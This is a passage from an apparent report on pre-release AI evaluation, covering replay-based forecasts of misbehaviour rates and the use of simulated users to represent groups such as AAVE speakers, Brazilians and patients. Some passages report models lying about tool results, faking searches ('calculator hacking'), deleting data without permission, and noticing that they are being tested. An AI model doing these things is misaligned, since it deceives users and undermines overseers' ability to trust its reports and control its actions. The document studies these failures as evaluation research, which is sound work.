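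Portuguese is the second most common language in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, though Zahra and colleagues don't list it separately. The company could probably find thousands of Portuguese prompts there, give them to its assistant and ask Brazilian reviewers to judge the answers. Those prompts would date from 2023 or earlier, and some would come from Portugal. The people who wrote them had also sought out a website for trying AI models, and most of the company's future users will never have done that.

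## Replaying old conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

Giving old prompts to a new model can also produce a forecast of how often it will misbehave. OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation. In June 2026 it published a test of the method on ChatGPT's reasoning models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

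1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grader, a language model with fixed instructions, label each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
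5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how a conversation develops once the user reacts to the new model. In early experiments, replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Replayed conversations have the advantage of rarely looking like tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

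### Harassment, from forecast to check

One of the tracked categories is harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content, other than hate speech, aimed at a person or group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in March, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not break the harassment policy, which amounts to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, was about 56, so the card forecast a fall of about a sixth. OpenAI expected the real rate to be even lower because the product has safeguards outside the model.

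After the release, Williams and colleagues made the replay more realistic and ran it again, which lowered the forecast to 36.5. They registered the new forecast on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The graders then measured the real rate on conversations from 12 to 26 March.

| | Harassment per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, real | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2, replayed | 37.6 |
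| GPT-5.4, forecast published in March | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4, revised forecast | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4, real | 63.4 |

The revised forecast was 1.7 times too low, and the rate rose although both forecasts predicted a fall. Chance can't explain a gap this large. With about 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 36.5 per 100,000 means about 73 flagged replies, so the standard error is only 12%.

The replay had also underestimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate by a factor of 1.5. If the bias is similar for both models, comparing their replays removes most of it. The replayed rate fell by 3% from GPT-5.2 to the new model. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, which is only 1.2 times too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adopts this kind of comparison for its forecasts.

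### Results across four releases

The full study used about 1.3 million conversations: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine others that were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 only supplied conversations for the next model's replay, so there were three sets of forecasts to check. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all three sets was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

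OpenAI's usual test uses challenging prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three releases give 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

| Real change in the rate | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
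| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Replay predicts better than the challenging prompts only for large changes, which matter most for a release decision. But three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions for large changes concern extremism. No model in the comparison failed any of the extremism prompts, so the result was a tie, which Williams and colleagues count as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay correctly predicts nine of the ten remaining large changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predict seven.

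Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the replay predicts. Going by the published rates, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. Seven of the actual changes were that large, three were smaller but in the predicted direction, and two went the other way. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, though the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

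Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

Reusing the previous rates was also the rival forecast in the study's main test. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts, then averaged over the 20 categories. The replay was better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The score gives a lot of weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decide it:

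| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate more than tripled, and the replay predicted the new level almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted a fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast. The replay lost on average, though it would have won if the test had left out fabricated facts, and would have lost by much more if the test had left out lying about tools.

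Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the replay, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least that much in all 11. In the other nine categories, the replay was closer in only three.

The replay did better against rates estimated from the challenging prompts, coming closer to the outcomes in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

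So far there has been little new misbehaviour to find. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and searching that model's replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

### Changed conversations and an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran an extra replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Let *r(5.4 → 5.2)* be GPT-5.4's rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, *r(5.4 → 5.4)* its rate when it replays its own, and *r(5.4)* its real rate. Then

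*r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]*.

The left side is the total error. In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 10, GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of two and the replay made it too low by a further factor of three, for a total factor of six. The errors can also partly cancel. If the forecast had been 40, the change in conversations would have made it too high by a factor of two, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.5 overall.

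With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so flaws in the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

Tool use is harder to replay because the result of a web search or command depends on the state of the world at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had only basic information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from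 guessing, when the simulating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

The 2.5 times figure is weak evidence that a change of users matters little. It compares people who used GPT-5.2 in December and January with people who used GPT-5.4 in March. They were customers of the same product a few weeks apart, and many were probably the same people. No new country or age group arrived between the two samples. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

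In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. OpenAI altered the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users may not be the cause. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

The replay seems to have improved. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the other misbehaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called experimental, because too much of the software had changed. A published forecast is useful as evidence largely because someone can check it later, which requires keeping the old method running.

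Newer models may also notice the replay more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases. The figure in the original work, based on a mix of models, was 0.76%.

### People and conversations left out

The ChatGPT forecasts rest on a filtered part of OpenAI's traffic. The study excluded:

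- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise;
- API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products;
- users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool;
- people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history;
- conversations with attached files;
- OpenAI's own employees.

These people and conversations probably differ from the rest in ways that affect misbehaviour. Someone who withholds data or opens a Temporary Chat may be asking about something more sensitive, and the model could misread a long attachment such as a contract. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in the excluded conversations, and the check after release can't show which, because it applies the same filters. A forecast could therefore match the measured rate exactly and still be far off for Enterprise customers.

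The average can also hide differences between groups in the sample. Suppose 1% of replies go to a group for which GPT-5.4's harassment rate is ten times as high as for everyone else. The overall rate would be only 9% higher than without the difference, much less than the method's typical error. The method also samples messages rather than people, so casual users, whom Hicke and Tomlinson found to differ from heavy users, have little effect on the average.

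### WildChat as a test on other people's conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public log of 2023 and 2024 described earlier, to find out whether outsiders could use the method without OpenAI's private data. This also tests whether the forecasts transfer between populations, because they were based on conversations with people who had tried a free chatbot on a programmers' website and were compared with real rates among ChatGPT users two or three years later.

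The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Individual errors can be much larger than the average of 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two older models to the comparison and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were worst for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, where the paper reports errors 37 times those in other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6 times for all forms of misalignment, because most of them belong to this group. However, a separate statistical score was also significantly worse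 for the group. WildChat has little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders can probably still learn something from such forecasts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or three can usually still distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone with access to several companies' models can also give them all the same conversations. Sheahan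 and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, though they had no real rates from the other companies to check against.

However, the researchers describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". A WildChat replay estimates how a model behaves with WildChat's users. OpenAI found that the estimate is also roughly right for ChatGPT's users by measuring both, for a few closely related models. The same log might predict a model's behaviour with Brazilian teenagers much less accurately, and an auditor without their conversations couldn't tell.

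The evidence is therefore good enough for finding common failures but too weak to support a strict limit. If a forecast can be off by a factor of 11, an auditor who wanted to be fairly sure that a rate was below 10 per 100,000 would need a forecast below 1 per 100,000. A replay of 100,000 conversations would then have to produce no flagged replies. The factor of 11 comes from predictions about the average ChatGPT user, so the error may be larger for a new user population.

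### Forecasts for separate user groups

To produce a forecast for each user group, a developer would have to know which conversations came from that group. OpenAI removes details that identify the account before replaying a conversation, so it would have to keep a broad label, such as country or age band. Language is easier to determine because it can be identified from the text.

The sample also needs enough conversations from the group to estimate its violation rate. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 violations. At GPT-5.4's overall harassment rate, that takes about 158,000 replies. For unsafe answers about self-harm, which occur at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, it takes 2.7 million. A group that supplies 1% of a sample of 200,000 replies would produce about one harassment violation at the same overall rate. The developer could replay more of the group's conversations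 than its share of the traffic, if it has them.

The graders would also need checking for each group. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models' errors vary widely between languages, and a grader that misses abuse in Hindi would make the forecast too low. Repeating the measurement after release with the same grader wouldn't expose the problem, because it would miss the same kind of abuse again.

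A company that does not yet have Brazilian users has none of their conversations to replay, so its first forecast for them would have to rely on the Portuguese prompts in a public log.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast for users of any particular language, country or age. Its GPT-6 Astra card reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and self-harm. These tests use deliberately difficult examples, and OpenAI says the scores are not estimates of how often the problems occur. The GPT-5.4 card compares answers to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI divides the difference by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. The test measures how the name affects the answer to the same request, but not the effect of any differences in what men and women ask.

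OpenAI's staff seem to be the only user group with separate forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed employees' coding tasks and predicted that serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the staff's real use then showed an increase of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, a replay of 54,218 employee tasks produced 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that these results are mainly evidence about use inside the company, because outside users bring different work.

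## Simulated users in place of real ones

A company that has no conversations from a new group to replay can generate some by giving a language model a persona prompt, which tells it to act as a member of that group. The company planning its Brazilian release might tell a model that it is a 58-year-old shopkeeper in Recife who wants to know whether the tax on a new van is deductible. The model writes the shopkeeper's messages and the assistant answers them until the request is settled or abandoned, and then an automatic grader judges whether the assistant succeeded. A thousand such conversations give a success rate for simulated Brazilian users before the release.

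An error about the group can enter at every step:

| Step | What the company assumes | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Brazilians will ask about these things | The list comes from American conversations and leaves out paying by instalments |
| Persona prompt | The description covers what matters about the person | The model fills the gaps with stereotypes |
| Simulated messages | Such people write and react this way | The model gives every relevant detail at once, in tidy standard Portuguese |
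| Grading | The grader is as accurate in Portuguese as in English | The grader marks down correct regional wording |

A simulator can produce an exaggerated character even from an accurate description. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) scored how closely conversations matched a description of the user's persona and goal. Real people's conversations scored 0.89 and those of prompted simulators scored 0.96, so the simulators matched the description more closely than the people it described. The difference was smaller with a second judge model, at 0.82 for real people and 0.85 for simulators.

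### Real and simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for real users from different groups. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent looks up and changes orders in a shop's database. In one task, the customer wants to swap a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive if there are several. The agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly right and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. Ordinary software checks both, so the grading doesn't depend on how well a language model interprets the customer's dialect.

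GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated users, who had a task but no persona. The researchers ran each retail task five times and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate over the 18 tasks at 50%.

Next they recruited nine groups of real people, with about 40 in each group except one. Six groups were American, with white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) each split into three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person acted out four of the tasks in English with the same agent, writing as they normally would.

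To compare the two kinds of user, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

*Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|*.

Here *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. At the hardest level, the agent had failed every time with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, a gap of 30.8 points. At the level where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans, a gap of 21.0 points. The weighted average gap over all six levels was 15.1 points.

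| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Gap | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| **All** | **50.6%** | **39.4%** | **11.2** | **11.7** | **20.3** |

For SAE speakers, the overall success rate almost equaled the simulated 50%, but only because overestimates at some levels canceled underestimates at others. For AAVE speakers, even the overall rate was far from the simulated one. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers.

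The success gap more than doubles from the youngest group to the oldest, but the researchers could find only 22 AAVE speakers over 55, so their rate of 33.4% is the least certain in the table. The difference in calibration error is 5.9 points in the youngest group, 10.3 in the middle one and 6.0 in the oldest, so it doesn't widen steadily with age. The study can't separate dialect from race, because every AAVE speaker in it was Black and every SAE speaker was white.

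The calibration errors partly reflect the agent's success rates. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated users, so a group with whom the agent does badly is automatically further from 50%. This accounts for about half of the AAVE speakers' error. Chance adds a little more, because a group of 40 people produces about 27 conversations at each level. With that few, even a perfect simulation would show an error of 4 or 5 points.

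Indian participants had a calibration error of 18.9, the same as AAVE speakers of that age. But the agent's success rate with Indian participants was 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the simulation was a poor guide to speakers of Indian English, but not that the agent served them worse.

### Giving the simulated user a nationality

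Seshadri and colleagues also tried adding a typical name and a large city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, to the prompt. Without this addition, the simulated success rate was 50.0%.

| | Real success | Simulated success with country prompt | Calibration error without it | Calibration error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46.2% | 55.6% | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 51.1% | 15.6 | 24.2 |
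| Nigeria | 43.7% | 47.8% | 17.6 | 18.1 |

The Indian persona improved the match within difficulty levels but moved the overall rate further from the real one. The Kenyan persona made both worse. The researchers saw no obvious stereotypes in any of these conversations, so reading them would not have revealed which persona had helped.

Telling the simulated users to be less polite had similarly mixed effects. They had used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people. The instruction reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. A company with no real users from a group couldn't tell whether such a change would help or hurt.

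Simulated conversations also fail for different reasons than real ones. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. In most of the real failures, the user had caused the problem, for instance by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. Some of this may come from the experiment, since a participant can misread a written task, whereas a real customer knows what they want. But real customers also leave things out, and a developer who studied only simulated failures would see less of that.

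Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, repeated the comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with 451 people, mostly English speakers in the United States, and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a user. Still, the best simulators had a calibration error of about 10 points, and separate batches of people differed by about 8 points. For the population in that study, the best simulators were therefore nearly as good a guide to success rates as another batch of people.

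### Patients who don't know what to mention

The gap was larger in a medical study from Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

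The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, but people often didn't include it in their answers.

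Simulated patients reproduced some of the drop in naming conditions, at most 57% of the gap between the models alone and real people, but none of the drop in choosing a course of action. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

The simulation couldn't reliably identify the difficult scenarios either. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 or 3 points higher at choosing an action. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but a company that used the simulated scores to decide which scenarios to test with real people could easily have picked the wrong ones.

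Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether the people using them would also do better. The later customer-service studies suggest that more capable models aren't automatically better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general capability and realism outside the GPT family.

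More recently, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82% to 84% of users simulated by three leading models. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure for real users with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier simulated users.

### Automatic judges and dialects

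Software can check a shop's database, but a person or another language model usually has to grade medical or legal advice. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that a judge model's errors about a dialect add to the simulator's errors. Caban cites a study of toxicity judgements in 60 language varieties, in which models agreed with one another more than with people. If a company uses three judge models and they agree, they may therefore all be making the same mistake.

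Caban describes the combined effect as a product. If choosing tasks, simulating users and grading preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of an evaluation's validity, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and errors can cancel. Suppose the assistant succeeds with 60% of real Brazilian users but 75% of simulated ones, because the simulated users are overly cooperative. If the judge wrongly fails a fifth of the good Portuguese answers and passes none of the bad ones, the measured rate is 0.8 × 75% = 60%. This matches the real rate only because the two errors cancel, so fixing the judge alone would raise the measured rate to 75%.

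No single correction will work for every judge and group. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated the quality of English customer-service conversations, especially how human the agent seemed. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 usually gave lower scores than native speakers did. The differences were larger for some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

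Grading by software can also be wrong. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 71% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong too, for instance if they don't notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The company would need Brazilian reviewers to look at a sample of the conversations and settle such cases.

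### Does calibration carry over to a new group?

Developers can adjust a simulator until it matches real people, but an adjustment based on some groups may not work for an untested one. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested directly whether such adjustments work for other groups, although with survey answers instead of conversations. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as if they were residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share choosing each answer with results from real surveys.

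To make the correction, Zerhoudi calculated how far the models' average for each possible answer was from the real share in seven of the countries, then subtracted this error from the predictions for the other five. Suppose the models overstate agreement with a statement by 15 points on average in the first seven countries, and predict 70% agreement in an eighth. The corrected prediction is 55%. If the real figure is 50%, the error falls from 20 points to 5. But if the models were right about the eighth country, the correction creates a 15-point error.

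The correction cut the average error in the five test countries by about a third, from 19.4 points to 12.9, without using any data from those countries. Subtracting the errors from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points, so the benefit came from a bias that the countries shared. An error of 13 points is still large for most purposes.

Agreement between simulators also doesn't show that they are right. Zerhoudi found that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. About a third of that common part differed from country to country, so a correction based on other countries can't remove it. Comparing the models can't reveal it either, because they all share it.

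Other work on surveys also found limited transfer. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from people's answers to most of the questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. These personas worked well for both small and large demographic groups, but personas based on a different survey did worse than relying on the model's general knowledge. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a similar problem with fine-tuning on survey data, which improves accuracy on familiar surveys but reduces it on unfamiliar ones.

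For conversations, the evidence is more about new tasks than new people. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) derived persona instructions from a large collection of real English conversations, mostly customer service. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, these instructions reduced the error in the estimate of the agent's success rate from 21 points to 12 with one underlying model. They made little difference with a second model and raised the error from 21 points to more than 30 with a third.

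The same system also worked fairly well for document writing. The finished documents differed in quality from real users' documents by 2.2 to 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 to 6.1 for a rival method and about 1 to 1.5 between two people doing the same task. On a demographically diverse set of casual conversations, 81% of simulated conversations closely resembled a real one in style, but only 69% of the real ones had a simulated counterpart. A simulator can therefore produce realistic users while leaving out many of the less typical ones.

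Phan and colleagues trained simulators on human conversations. All the trained simulators they tested came within 10.3 points of the success rate with real users, while general-purpose models were at least 14.9 points off. The comparison didn't hold out any group of people, so it can't show how well the simulators would represent a group missing from their training data. *CustomerSim* (2026), whose retail personas are all American, advises researchers to check a simulator against real conversations from the population they want to simulate.

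### What simulated users are good for

Ordinary participants can be cheap, even though cost is the usual argument for simulation. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298 people, excluding fees and staff time. Simulation saves more when a company wants to repeat thousands of conversations with every new version. It is also tempting when a group is hard to recruit, as older AAVE speakers were for Seshadri and colleagues, but the evaluator then has few real conversations to check the simulation against.

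The case for simulated users is stronger when a test could hurt people. A company shouldn't try out an untested assistant on suicidal people to see how it responds to them. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) instead simulated people seeking emotional help, starting from problems described on Reddit. Three graduate students in clinical psychology judged how realistic the conversations were. Their ratings can screen out implausible simulated users, but can't show how a real person in distress would react to the assistant's advice.

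Simulated users can also reveal failures, but not how common those failures are among real users. If the assistant tells a simulated Brazilian with chest pain to wait until Monday, its advice is dangerous no matter who wrote the messages. A Brazilian reviewer can say whether a real patient might write something similar, and the company can fix the problem before release. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because any upper limit on the failure rate calculated from simulated conversations applies to the simulated population, not to real Brazilians.

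Simulated users, like replayed conversations, are safer for comparing two versions of an assistant than for estimating a rate, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. The comparison would still be wrong if one version handled cooperative users well but struggled with terse ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

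Results from real people can also show how useful the simulation is. Suppose the company has 100 real Brazilian conversations, each on a different task, and simulated results for those tasks and thousands of others. If simulated users did better on the 100 tasks than on the rest, those tasks were probably easy, and the company can lower its estimate of how well Brazilians do overall. If the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is *r*, the best such adjustment makes the 100 conversations as informative as *100 / (1 − r²)* conversations would be without it. That is about 526 conversations if *r* is 0.9, but only 110 if *r* is 0.3. If there is no correlation, as Bean and colleagues found for naming conditions, the simulated conversations add nothing to the estimate.
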